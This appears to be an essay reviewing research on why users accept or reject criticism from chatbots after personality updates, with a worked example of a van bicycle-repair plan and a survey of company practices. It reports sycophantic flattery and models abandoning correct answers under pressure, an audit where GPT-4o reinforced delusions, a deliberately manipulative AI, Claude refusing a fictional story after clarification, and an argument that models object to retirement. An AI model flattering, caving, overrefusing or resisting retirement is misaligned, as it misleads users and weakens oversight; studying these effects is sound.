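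In both German experiments, the human and AI sources differed most in how willing people were to ask them for feedback again. In the second, willingness averaged 5.0 out of 7 for the human and 3.1 for the AI. The researchers connect this to how distant people felt from the AI, which is different from being suspicious of it. Chatbot users usually choose to ask for feedback, so they may feel less distant than employees who are assigned an AI supervisor.

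*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong et al., 2021) reports a field experiment at a company that separated the effect of AI feedback's quality from the effect of its reputation. Feedback from an AI improved employees' productivity, but telling them it came from an AI reduced the benefit. Not all of the feedback was criticism, so the result shows a general distrust of AI feedback more than a reaction to bad news.

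A study of trainee teachers, *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), found a similar pattern. Trainees accepted feedback actually written by a language model slightly more than an expert's, with average scores of 8.25 and 7.95. But feedback they believed came from a model averaged 6.90, compared with 8.48 for feedback they believed came from an expert. Prejudice against machines could explain this gap, but the trainees may also have guessed that poor feedback came from a machine because it was poor.

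Experiments that change only the label avoid this problem. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes one by Nazaretsky and colleagues, in which people rated AI feedback lower after learning its source, especially for genuineness. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues that found no significant overall difference between AI and human feedback in how much people learned or how they perceived the feedback, though the individual studies varied widely.

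Machines therefore have no general advantage as critics. They seem to do best when people think the task suits a machine, and when the alternative is a person whose judgement would embarrass them. Most of these experiments measured reactions to one imagined or invented verdict, but a user who has talked to Claude every evening for months has much more to base a reaction on, including any motives they have already ascribed to it or to Anthropic.

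### When the machine seems to want something

Garvey and colleagues also made the AI agent more humanlike, and people then saw stronger intentions behind its offers. As a result, they gave it more credit for a good offer and more blame for a bad one. The American Marketing Association accordingly warns companies in *Strategies for leveraging AI in the customer experience* that a humanlike AI can arouse suspicion when it delivers unexpectedly bad news.

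In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found that when a robot supervisor gave negative feedback, people retaliated more if the robot seemed human than if it seemed mechanical. They did not compare the robots with a human boss, so a humanlike robot may still provoke less retaliation than a person would.

An AI may attract hostility even without a human appearance. *Shame or Anger?* combines a scenario experiment with a survey of employees. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, criticism from leaders caused more shame and criticism from an AI caused more anger, particularly among people who disliked algorithms. That anger might be directed at the AI or at the employer who chose to use it to judge people.

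A chatbot's manner alone can also make it seem to want something. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compares three styles of chatbot feedback. Several people complained that the most direct chatbot had "an agenda", and one said it "seemed to have its mind made up" before the conversation. They may only have meant that it was inflexible, which is how the researchers describe these complaints, but people who talk about a chatbot's agenda are no longer treating it as a neutral tool.

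Together, these results suggest that people can accept bad news more readily from a machine because it seems to have no motives. Users who begin to see motives behind the machine may lose that readiness, but this is an inference. Garvey and Yam changed how human the machine seemed, not whether people had a reason to distrust the company that made it. Research on suspicion between people points in the same direction, but none of these experiments made users suspect a chatbot's maker and then measured whether they accepted the chatbot's criticism.

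The effect should also depend on which motive the user suspects. Someone who thinks Anthropic wants to keep people talking should find Claude's criticism easier to believe, because it works against that aim. Someone who thinks the company is afraid of lawsuits may dismiss a warning about a risky plan, because such a company would want the warning there even if the plan was sound. The applicant suspects cost-cutting, which is a reason to doubt how carefully Claude read the letter, but not to think it would invent a fault. The applicant could check the criticism in about a minute by rereading the letter for a single achievement.

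## What a change of personality does to the acceptance of honest answers

Ruth and Colin each ask a chatbot about a plan to repair bicycles from a van, forecasting twelve repairs a day at $60 each. Both chatbots reply, accurately and in the same dry words, that a repair takes about 45 minutes and the drive to each customer another 30, so twelve repairs would take fifteen hours. One person could do only six in an eight-hour day and would earn half the forecast income.

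Ruth's chatbot has always talked like this. Colin's was warm until an update this week, and last week it called the van a wonderful idea. Ruth only has to make sense of the answer she got, but Colin also has to work out why the tone and the answer have changed.

Researchers do not seem to have tested Colin's situation. Their experiments compare people's reactions to agreeable and critical chatbots, but no chatbot changes its manner during the experiment. The results are good evidence about how people take disagreement, but weaker evidence about how they take it from a chatbot that used to agree with them.

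### Flattery, trust and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where members ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions in the imagined dispute. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight rounds.

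After these live chats, people with the flattering chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both differences were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

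People nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's competence and integrity 6 to 9 percent higher than the critical one's, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. So they trusted the critical chatbot less, but behaved more as if they had accepted what it said.

That comparison had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether the criticism humbled people, or whether it did nothing and the flattery made the others more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues had looked at neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement.

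Two of their other results bear on Colin. One experiment labelled the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI. People trusted the replies less when they were labelled as AI, but flattery swayed them just as much. Another experiment compared warm, human-sounding replies with machine-like ones and found no significant difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If that holds more widely, a reply's verdict matters more than its style. But each participant read only one style, so nobody experienced a change from a style they were used to.

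### Disagreement looks like bias

Conversations about politics show a similar gap between what people think of a chatbot and how it affects their opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, one told to question them, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

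People preferred chatbots that agreed with them and saw these as unbiased, although the chatbots had instructions to take their side. They saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. Yet talking with a disagreeing chatbot made people's views less certain and less extreme, while talking with an agreeing one made them more certain and more extreme.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the agreeing chatbots' effect on certainty, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. This is mildly encouraging for Colin. An update that removes the validation would spoil his enjoyment, but a fact such as a count of hours could still persuade him, even if he thinks the chatbot has turned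 against his plan.

People can also call a chatbot biased without ascribing a motive to it, since lopsided training data may have caused a bias that nobody wanted. The ratings that Rathje and colleagues report don't separate perceived bias from perceived motive.

### Separating the tone from the disagreement

An update can make a chatbot colder, more critical or both, and users see the combined result. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied tone and disagreement independently. In the study, 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised people or kept a neutral tone, and it either shifted to their opinion or kept giving both sides. Afterwards people rated its authenticity, partly by saying whether it was "pretending something just to please its users", which is close to a question about motive.

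| Perceived authenticity, out of 7 | Went on giving both sides | Came round to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Kept a neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

People became suspicious when the chatbot praised them as well as agreeing with them, but not when it agreed in a neutral voice. In the neutral case, one man thought the chatbot agreed because he "was making good points", although it had instructions to side with him whatever he said.

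Colin's update moves him from the top right of the table to the bottom left. By these averages, his chatbot would seem about as sincere as before. But people also felt more reactance, the urge to resist pressure, when the chatbot kept giving both sides (an average of 2.75) than when it came to agree with them (2.09). Colin may therefore feel that the chatbot is pressuring him, even if he doesn't feel deceived.

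The table calls for some caution because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the praising versions 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and compliments, and the neutral ones 4.81. Giving both sides of a public debate is also much gentler than telling someone their income forecast is double what it should be.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave each version of a chatbot the same instructions about tone and varied only whether it affirmed people's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. In their longest study, 1,364 people either discussed personal decisions with one of the three versions, in twelve conversations over three weeks, or joined a control group without a chatbot. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, such as neglecting sleep. People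 with the affirming version felt better understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, though advice to do what one already wants is easy to follow.

In another of their studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each version in random order, under the names Model A, B and C, and picked one to continue with. The affirming version was chosen by 54.6 percent. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. People were no more likely to pick the version they tried first. Many participants went from being praised to being criticized within minutes, but they knew they were switching models, so they had no change in a single model's personality to explain.

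Warmth and agreement are also hard to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compares models before and after training for warmth. The rewriting instructions in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), call for more caring language with every fact unchanged. The researchers asked the models each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is X"). If a model answers the plain question correctly but adopts the user's mistake in the other version, the stated belief probably caused the error. As the title says, training for warmth can make models less accurate and more inclined to agree.

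So last week's warm chatbot may have assessed Colin's plan less accurately than this week's dry one. But an update can change many things besides warmth, so a colder tone doesn't show that a chatbot has become more accurate.

### Liking a chatbot less and still using its advice

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) looked at opinions and at what people do with feedback on their own writing. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. The "objective" one was told to stay respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were flattering to different degrees, and the fourth had no personality instructions.

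In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback.

| | Objective version | No personality instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.73 | 4.26 |
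| Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| Discussions after which people were less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| Words added to an email after feedback | 14.7 | 8.9 |
| Improvement in the email's score, out of 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

People clearly liked and trusted the objective version less, and found it less respectful. But they changed their opinions about as often after talking to it, and lost confidence more often. Writers who used it made longer additions, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the mildly flattering version (6.7 words). The final emails, scored by another AI model, did not differ significantly in quality.

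Emails improved no less with feedback from the less trusted chatbot, which suggests that people did not reject its feedback. But this evidence is weak, because the trust ratings came from the people in the discussions, not the people writing emails. Adding a sentence to a complaint about headphones also takes little effort, whereas Colin may have to give up a plan he has told his friends about.

### Four readings of one criticism

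Ruth will probably take the criticism as information about her plan, because nothing else has changed that would explain it, unless her chatbot criticises everything and she has stopped listening. Colin can explain the same words in several ways, and each suggests a different next step. The steps below are predictions, since nobody seems to have tracked what users do after reaching each explanation.

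Colin may think his plan is weak. He then checks the arithmetic and finds it correct. He might group customers by neighbourhood, which could cut the average drive to ten minutes and make room for eight repairs a day. He might raise his price or drop the idea. He would also have to conclude that last week's praise was wrong, which is easier to accept once he knows how little it can take to get such praise. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems when the user did and didn't add a remark. The version without personality instructions gave more positive feedback in 79.5 percent of the comparisons that had a winner when the user claimed to have written the piece, and in 94.7 percent when the user claimed to really like it.

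If he thinks the model got worse, he will look for a better one. He may paste the plan into a rival chatbot or go back to an older version. A second opinion is a sensible response to doubt if he asks for it neutrally. But if he writes that he loves the plan and that his usual chatbot has become useless, the other model will probably praise the plan too, and he will probably take that as proof that the update made his usual chatbot worse.

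He may instead decide that the company is protecting itself. Then he'll read the criticism as a disclaimer, like the advice to consult a professional, and skip to the part he considers useful. The content of the criticism should make him doubt this, because a company afraid of lawsuits has a reason to warn him that many small businesses fail, but hardly any reason to count his repairs.

Colin may instead feel that the model dislikes him. Few users would say so in earnest, but someone who has chatted with it every evening might half believe it. He would then try to repair the relationship rather than revise the plan. He might apologise, explain how much the van means to him or argue. Arguing can make a model give in even when it is right. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly defend a wrong answer to factual questions, the version without personality instructions ended up correct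 on only 59.6 percent of them, and the most flattering version on 8.7 percent. Colin could therefore persuade the model to accept a plan that still requires him to fit fifteen hours of work into a day.

Colin may be right to blame the model or the company, because an update can make a model worse in the same week that someone writes a weak plan. But blaming them distracts him from checking the arithmetic.

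### Users who want bluntness

Many people say they don't want praise. In April 2025, users complained loudly about GPT-4o's flattery, and users of GPT-5.2 later objected to comfort they had not asked for. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain's own participants did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the version given no instructions, so adding flattery to an already agreeable chatbot seems to gain little.

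Some people enjoy disagreement when it also acknowledges their view. Thirteen participants told Sun and Wang that they appreciated being pushed to consider other opinions, and one liked that the chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". Twenty-six were sceptical of the version that both praised and agreed with them, and one compared it to a "yes man". When Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice of three models, 45.4 percent did not choose the affirming one.

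These complaints are consistent with the higher ratings for flattery in other experiments if people object mainly to flattery they notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one of which was sycophantic. The vast majority could not tell the two response styles apart and rated both chatbots highly for helpfulness and reliability. Yet when asked in interviews about chatbots in everyday life, a dozen participants described one that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them.

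Some people who ask for honesty dislike getting it, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the flattery it replaced. In April 2025 the flattery was absurd, and removing it was a relief. But Colin never noticed that his chatbot was flattering him. He took "wonderful idea" as an assessment, so he thinks the update has replaced good judgment with grumpiness.

### When the pushback is mistaken

A chatbot that disagrees more can also disagree when it shouldn't. In July 2026 the technology writer Andrew Grush complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude had become preachy and had begun to misread his intentions. He had asked it to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, saying it was uncomfortable presenting such a thing as fact, and refused again after he explained that this was fiction and that only the aliens presented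 it as fact. He then gave the same prompts to the same model, Sonnet 5, in a new conversation, and it went along with the story without objecting.

Grush was right to reject Claude's objection, and he could say what was wrong with it. Claude had confused what a character asserts with what the author asserts. The second conversation also suggests that Claude wasn't following a firm rule when it refused.

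His explanation is less convincing. He suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety measures to reassure the government, which had accused Fable 5 of being a security risk. But a general tightening should have affected Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 alike, and he had a good deal of trouble with Sonnet 4.6 and the least with the two Opus models. He also wondered, apparently as a joke, whether Claude was "sick of my pointless questions". He could see that the objection was mistaken without either theory.

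In the article's poll, which drew 168 votes, 36 percent of voters thought Claude had become way too preachy, 14 percent had run into the problem once or twice, and 39 percent had had no problems. Readers who open an article about Claude getting worse and then vote are hardly typical users, so the poll can't show how common the problem was.

Even a model with good instructions is sometimes wrong when it keeps its answer under pressure. The objective version in the tests by Naveed and Fain resisted pressure far better than the others but still ended up wrong on 18 percent of the factual questions. A user who accepted every disagreement from it would sometimes give up a correct belief.

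Starting a new conversation, as Grush did, is a fair test of whether an objection is stable, but it also makes good criticism easy to avoid. Suppose Colin's chatbot would point out the fifteen-hour day in 80 percent of fresh conversations. If he keeps starting new ones until the criticism is missing, he has a 67 percent chance of getting such a conversation within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). He would do better to decide in advance to ask five times and count how often the criticism comes up.

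### From a changed tone to a rejected answer

The claim that a change of personality makes people reject honest answers assumes that users see intent in the new tone, trust the model less as a result, and therefore dismiss the next unwelcome answer. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but with chatbots whose manner stayed the same throughout.

There is little direct evidence that users infer intent from a chatbot's tone. Forum posts show that some do, but they leave out everyone who noticed a change and didn't think it mattered. The participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* attributed differences between answers to the wording of their prompts and the nature of the task, neither of which implies bad intent. However, people who talked to Sun and Wang's most flattering chatbot were more inclined to think it was pretending to please them. A chatbot's manner can therefore suggest a motive,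 at least when it is too pleasant. No study has tested whether coldness does the same, or whether it does so more when it is new.

There is better evidence that seeing a bad motive lowers trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people dealt with a manipulative AI, some through an interface that exposed its tactics. Those with the interface rated their trust in the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, versus 5.02 among people without it. Their intention to rely on its advice changed less than their opinion of its character. When the researchers told everyone the AI's real incentive at the end, those who had used the interface still rated its advice lower.

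That AI really was manipulative, and the participants had seen how, while Colin is only guessing at a motive. The motive he suspects may also do less damage to his trust, since a company that wants to save money is not necessarily trying to mislead him about bicycles.

The step from lower trust to rejected feedback looks the weakest. People gave lower ratings to the chatbots that criticised them, argued with them or put accuracy first, but still seem to have taken in some of what those chatbots wrote. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports the same for an assistant with a bad record. Over four rounds, as people learned how often it was wrong, the share of disagreements in which it persuaded them fell from 56 to 35 percent. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61 percent of them on the final question, significantly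 more than chance.

People distrusted that assistant because of its mistakes, though, and suspicion of its motives may have a different effect. Pupils who mistrusted their school did make worse use of a teacher's criticism. In all these experiments, the chatbot was also trying to change an opinion or an answer, which is less painful for the user than accurate criticism of something they have worked on for months.

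A change of tone could also make people reject criticism even if they don't suspect the company's motives. Colin may dislike the new voice and read it less carefully. If so, convincing him that the company meant well would not help, but a friendlier opening sentence might.

The effect of tone on rejection could be small even if tone affects perceived intent, intent affects trust, and trust affects whether users reject an answer. If each of these three steps has a correlation of 0.5, which is strong for psychology, and tone affects rejection only through them, the correlation between a changed tone and a rejected answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A study would need about 500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

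Such a study could put people in Ruth's and Colin's places. Half would use a blunt chatbot for a week and the other half a warm one. Everyone would then get the same accurate criticism in the same blunt words. The researchers would ask what people thought had caused the tone and how much they trusted the chatbot. Then they would check whether each person's plan still included twelve repairs a day.

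## How companies respond, and what notice, explanation and choice can do

Colin might press the thumbs-down button under the answer about his bicycle van, complain on a forum or cancel his subscription. If enough users react as he did, the company may make the next version warm again. Users who liked the dry version will then wonder why it changed.

### From complaint to product

Complaints can affect the next model through managers, who may read them and decide what to train for, or through users' ratings, which may feed into training, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Companies also have a financial reason to listen. De Freitas and colleagues found that forum posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321 after Replika removed erotic role-play.

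A company can't learn much from ratings about why people are unhappy, because a thumbs-down on a rude answer looks the same as a thumbs-down on a correct answer that somebody didn't want to hear.

OpenAI responded several times to complaints about ChatGPT's personality after August 2025. Users called GPT-5 cold, so the company brought back GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer. On 12 November it released GPT-5.1, which was warmer still. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* quoted Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, as saying that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs." With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also increased the number of selectable styles to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky,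 Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. A small group of users could adjust how concise and warm the answers were and how many emojis they contained.

The GPT-5.1 announcement included sample answers to a user who had spilled coffee before a meeting and worried that everyone thought they were an idiot. The new model's answer ended, "Take a breath. You're good." Users of the next model, GPT-5.2, complained about this kind of comfort, and OpenAI promised less of it in GPT-5.3 Instant. The company says that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so complaints about coldness probably contributed to the unwanted comfort, though training for conversations with distressed people may have too.

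OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT through 2026. It made the everyday model more conversational in January, "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February, and more natural in everyday conversation on 28 May. In June, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) described the default model as more conversational again. By October, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they were wrong, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from PCWPlus.

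OpenAI also cited its response to user feedback to justify retiring GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to GPT-4o's users, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring the model would let it focus on the models most people used.

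That 0.1 percent is a share of all users, but OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for those who paid. If one user in twenty pays, it amounts to 2 percent of the people who could choose the model. If half of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1 percent of them would be 400,000 people. The figure doesn't measure preference alone, because people had to pick GPT-4o from a menu of older models.

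Some of those users presumably moved to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made warmer for people like them. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o.

### Correcting a fault or rewarding agreement

A company that stops its model from telling calm people to calm down has improved it. But if users dislike a model because it notices that twelve repairs won't fit into a day, making it notice less only makes it more agreeable. Unfortunately, users may complain in both cases that the model is cold or preachy.

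The campaign for GPT-4o probably mixed the two. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes an audit in which another AI model played a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudo-scientific ideas. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per answer as GPT-5, including reinforcing delusions and praising the user excessively. People who wanted GPT-4o back were therefore asking for a model that was worse in this respect. But GPT-5 also rarely pushed back, so OpenAI could hardly have defended GPT-5's coldness as necessary for honesty.

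Warmth can also make an answer less accurate, as experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues showed. OpenAI's coffee example suggests how. GPT-5 told the worried user that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 Thinking answered, "no, they didn't", and added that the others probably respected the user for carrying on, though it had no more information about the meeting than GPT-5 did. One pair of answers can't show how the models differ in general, but OpenAI chose this pair to advertise the new tone.

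A company can check whether it is giving in to users too much by collecting 100 plans with known flaws, like Colin's, and counting how often each version of the model mentions the flaw. If the dry version does so 80 times and the warm one 78 times, the company has changed little except the tone. If the warm version does so only 55 times, the company has made its advice worse to please users.

The plans should cover many subjects, because a test that used only business plans could miss the subjects where flattery is most common. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of all the conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships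 and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the new version. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, but it could still reward flattery, since Colin might stay satisfied until he had bought the van.

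### Advance notice

A company can also try to change how users interpret an update. Announcing it in advance confirms the first two claims in "they did this on purpose", that the manner will change and that somebody chose the change, but it doesn't settle the motive. Users who had blamed themselves or chance can stop doing so, but the announcement also confirms the suspicions of users who thought there was a plan.

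There is some evidence that notice makes a loss easier to bear. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended. The warning helped strongly attached people most. However, the experiment was about an ending, and warnings may work differently when a companion stays but turns cold.

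Do and colleagues themselves collected 30 disruptions to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models and restrictions. They rated each on four risks:

- how far it interrupted the relationship
- how vulnerable the affected users were
- how poorly the company communicated
- how little help it gave with the transition, such as a way to export data or keep the old version.

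For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. On several measures, the reaction was worse when the disruption interrupted the relationship more or the company gave little help. The paper's main findings do not identify poor communication as a similar factor, which suggests a warning alone may matter less than practical help.

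The sample may hide some of the benefit of notice, though. The study by Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost access completely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. A change that a company announced so well that nobody minded would not appear in the data.

Companies differ in how much notice they give. After the protests of August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o (TechBriefly, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*, 2026), but its users got 15 days.

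| Model | Announced | Last day or retirement date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| OpenAI o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 for developers | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI gave business and education customers longer to adjust, letting them keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

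Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to giving developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also lists the earliest date each model might be retired, which for Claude Fable 5.1 is 1 September 2027. It is easier to hold a company to a specific number of days than to a promise of "plenty" of notice. But neither the notice period nor the date would have helped the user who got four dry sentences, because Anthropic can rewrite Claude's system prompt without retiring a model.

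Notice can also lead people to see more change than there is. An announcement of a slight change in tone might make users suspicious of every short answer, just as the option to go back made people expect to grieve more for a companion that hadn't changed.

### Change logs and labels

If a company's change log, a dated list of updates, covers the model's manner, users can check whether a change they noticed matches one the company made. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not properly announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations.

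The log has improved since then and now records even small changes, such as fewer teasers at the end of answers. But its descriptions are often hard to test. A user can count teasers but can't easily tell whether a reply is "more measured". None of the log's five entries on tone between January and May 2026 lists a drawback of the new tone. The log can also be late. GPT-5.2's thinking time was reduced on 10 January, but the change appears only in an entry dated 4 February.

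In August 2026, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear. According to Viltovsky's Russian article *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, a TechRadar writer looked for the reason and found that OpenAI had revised its Model Spec that week. Under the revised rules, ChatGPT avoids profanity by default, but the context or the user's style can override this. Some users said the chatbot was copying them. Another, who never swore at it, thought it was trying to sound more human. The rules partly explained the behaviour, but it remained unclear whether OpenAI had deliberately allowed more swearing or caused it by accident.

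If the change was deliberate, the company could have told users so with one line in its change log. But it can't list a side effect it hasn't noticed, and a new entry can lead users to blame the update for bad answers they got by chance that day.

A visible label naming the model that is answering only lets users see whether the software has switched models. In the dispute over OpenAI's safety router, a label would have ended the secrecy, but users would still have objected to being switched. A label can also give users a new reason to be suspicious if it contains a word like "mini".

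The model's name alone isn't enough, either, because its behaviour can change while the name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that tests of the same model endpoint (the address through which developers reach a model) gave opposite results two months apart. A useful label would therefore include a version date, so that users could look up that version in the log.

### Stated reasons and public accounts

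The claim about motive is the hardest of the three to settle, because users usually have only the company's word for it. The landlord experiment suggests that giving a reason doesn't necessarily reduce anger, but a reason that convinces people the company meant well may help more.

A company's reason for a change is harder to believe when it mentions only the user's benefit but the company obviously gains too. Around the launch of GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to its reasoning model. A copy of the release note on devicebase, a site that collects product updates, gives the purpose as "to maximize choice". Free users could still select the reasoning model from a menu, but many people never open such menus, so the change probably also saved computing power. Users who already suspect cost-cutting will notice that the stated purpose doesn't mention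 this saving.

Anthropic has been more direct about retiring models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number the company keeps available. Users may dislike this reason, but it is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter the company. This is an inference from the research on suspicion, not a finding about chatbot updates.

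A company's explanation for a change should shift a user's view less if a company with a worse motive would be likely to give the same explanation. Suppose Colin thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his chatbot became colder to save money. The company says it wanted to reduce flattery. If a company trying to reduce flattery would say so 90 percent of the time, and a cost-cutting company would say so 70 percent of the time, the statement should lower his estimate only to 25 percent (0.21 ÷ 0.84).

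Evidence that users can check would be more convincing. The company might publish figures showing that answers are as long as before and use as much computing, and developers might confirm them. If an honest company could provide this evidence 60 percent of the time and a cost-cutting one 10 percent, Colin's estimate of the chance that the company is cutting costs should fall from 30 percent to about 7 percent (0.03 ÷ 0.45).

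A full public account of a fault can address all three claims by giving dates, decisions and reasons. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems both included much of this information, but neither convinced everyone.

By explaining a change, a company can also lead users to doubt its competence, if it admits a bug, or its motives, if it admits a deliberate choice. The explanation also gives users a standard for judging the company later. Users found OpenAI's unlabelled safety router in September 2025, less than five months after the company had promised to communicate even subtle changes.

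### Keeping old models

Access to the old model lets users test whether the model has changed, though it doesn't explain why the company changed it. People who dislike the new manner can also keep using the old model.

People expected to mourn a cold companion less when they had the option to go back, mainly because the companion then seemed less like a different individual. They still expected to mourn more than people whose companion was unchanged. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers a reason. It proposes that people feel they have lost a companion when an update alters several of the traits they know it by and they can't fit the new behaviour into their picture of it. If that is right, companies could reduce the loss by changing fewer recognisable traits at once.

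The main companies keep old models available for a while but promise little beyond that. OpenAI left GPT-5 available to paying users for three months after GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations use some older models for a limited period. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring an old model back, but preserving the weights doesn't keep the model available to users in the meantime.

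*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, partly because so many people liked its character. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

If a company restores an old model only temporarily, users can lose it twice, as happened to people who got GPT-4o back in August and lost it again in February. Old models also keep their faults, so a company that keeps a flattering model available for the people most attached to it may leave them with the worst advice.

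How a company retires a model can also encourage people to see the model as a victim. Anthropic interviews its models before retirement and records their preferences, partly because it is unsure whether they have interests that matter morally. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) argues that many older Claude models strongly object to retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. Whether or not that is true, users who read such interviews may find it easier to believe that a company is acting against a companion's will.

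### Letting users set the personality

If Colin picks the dry tone himself, he doesn't have to guess why his chatbot is dry. User settings therefore deal with the second claim better than an explanation can. The company still decides which settings exist, what they do and which one is the default.

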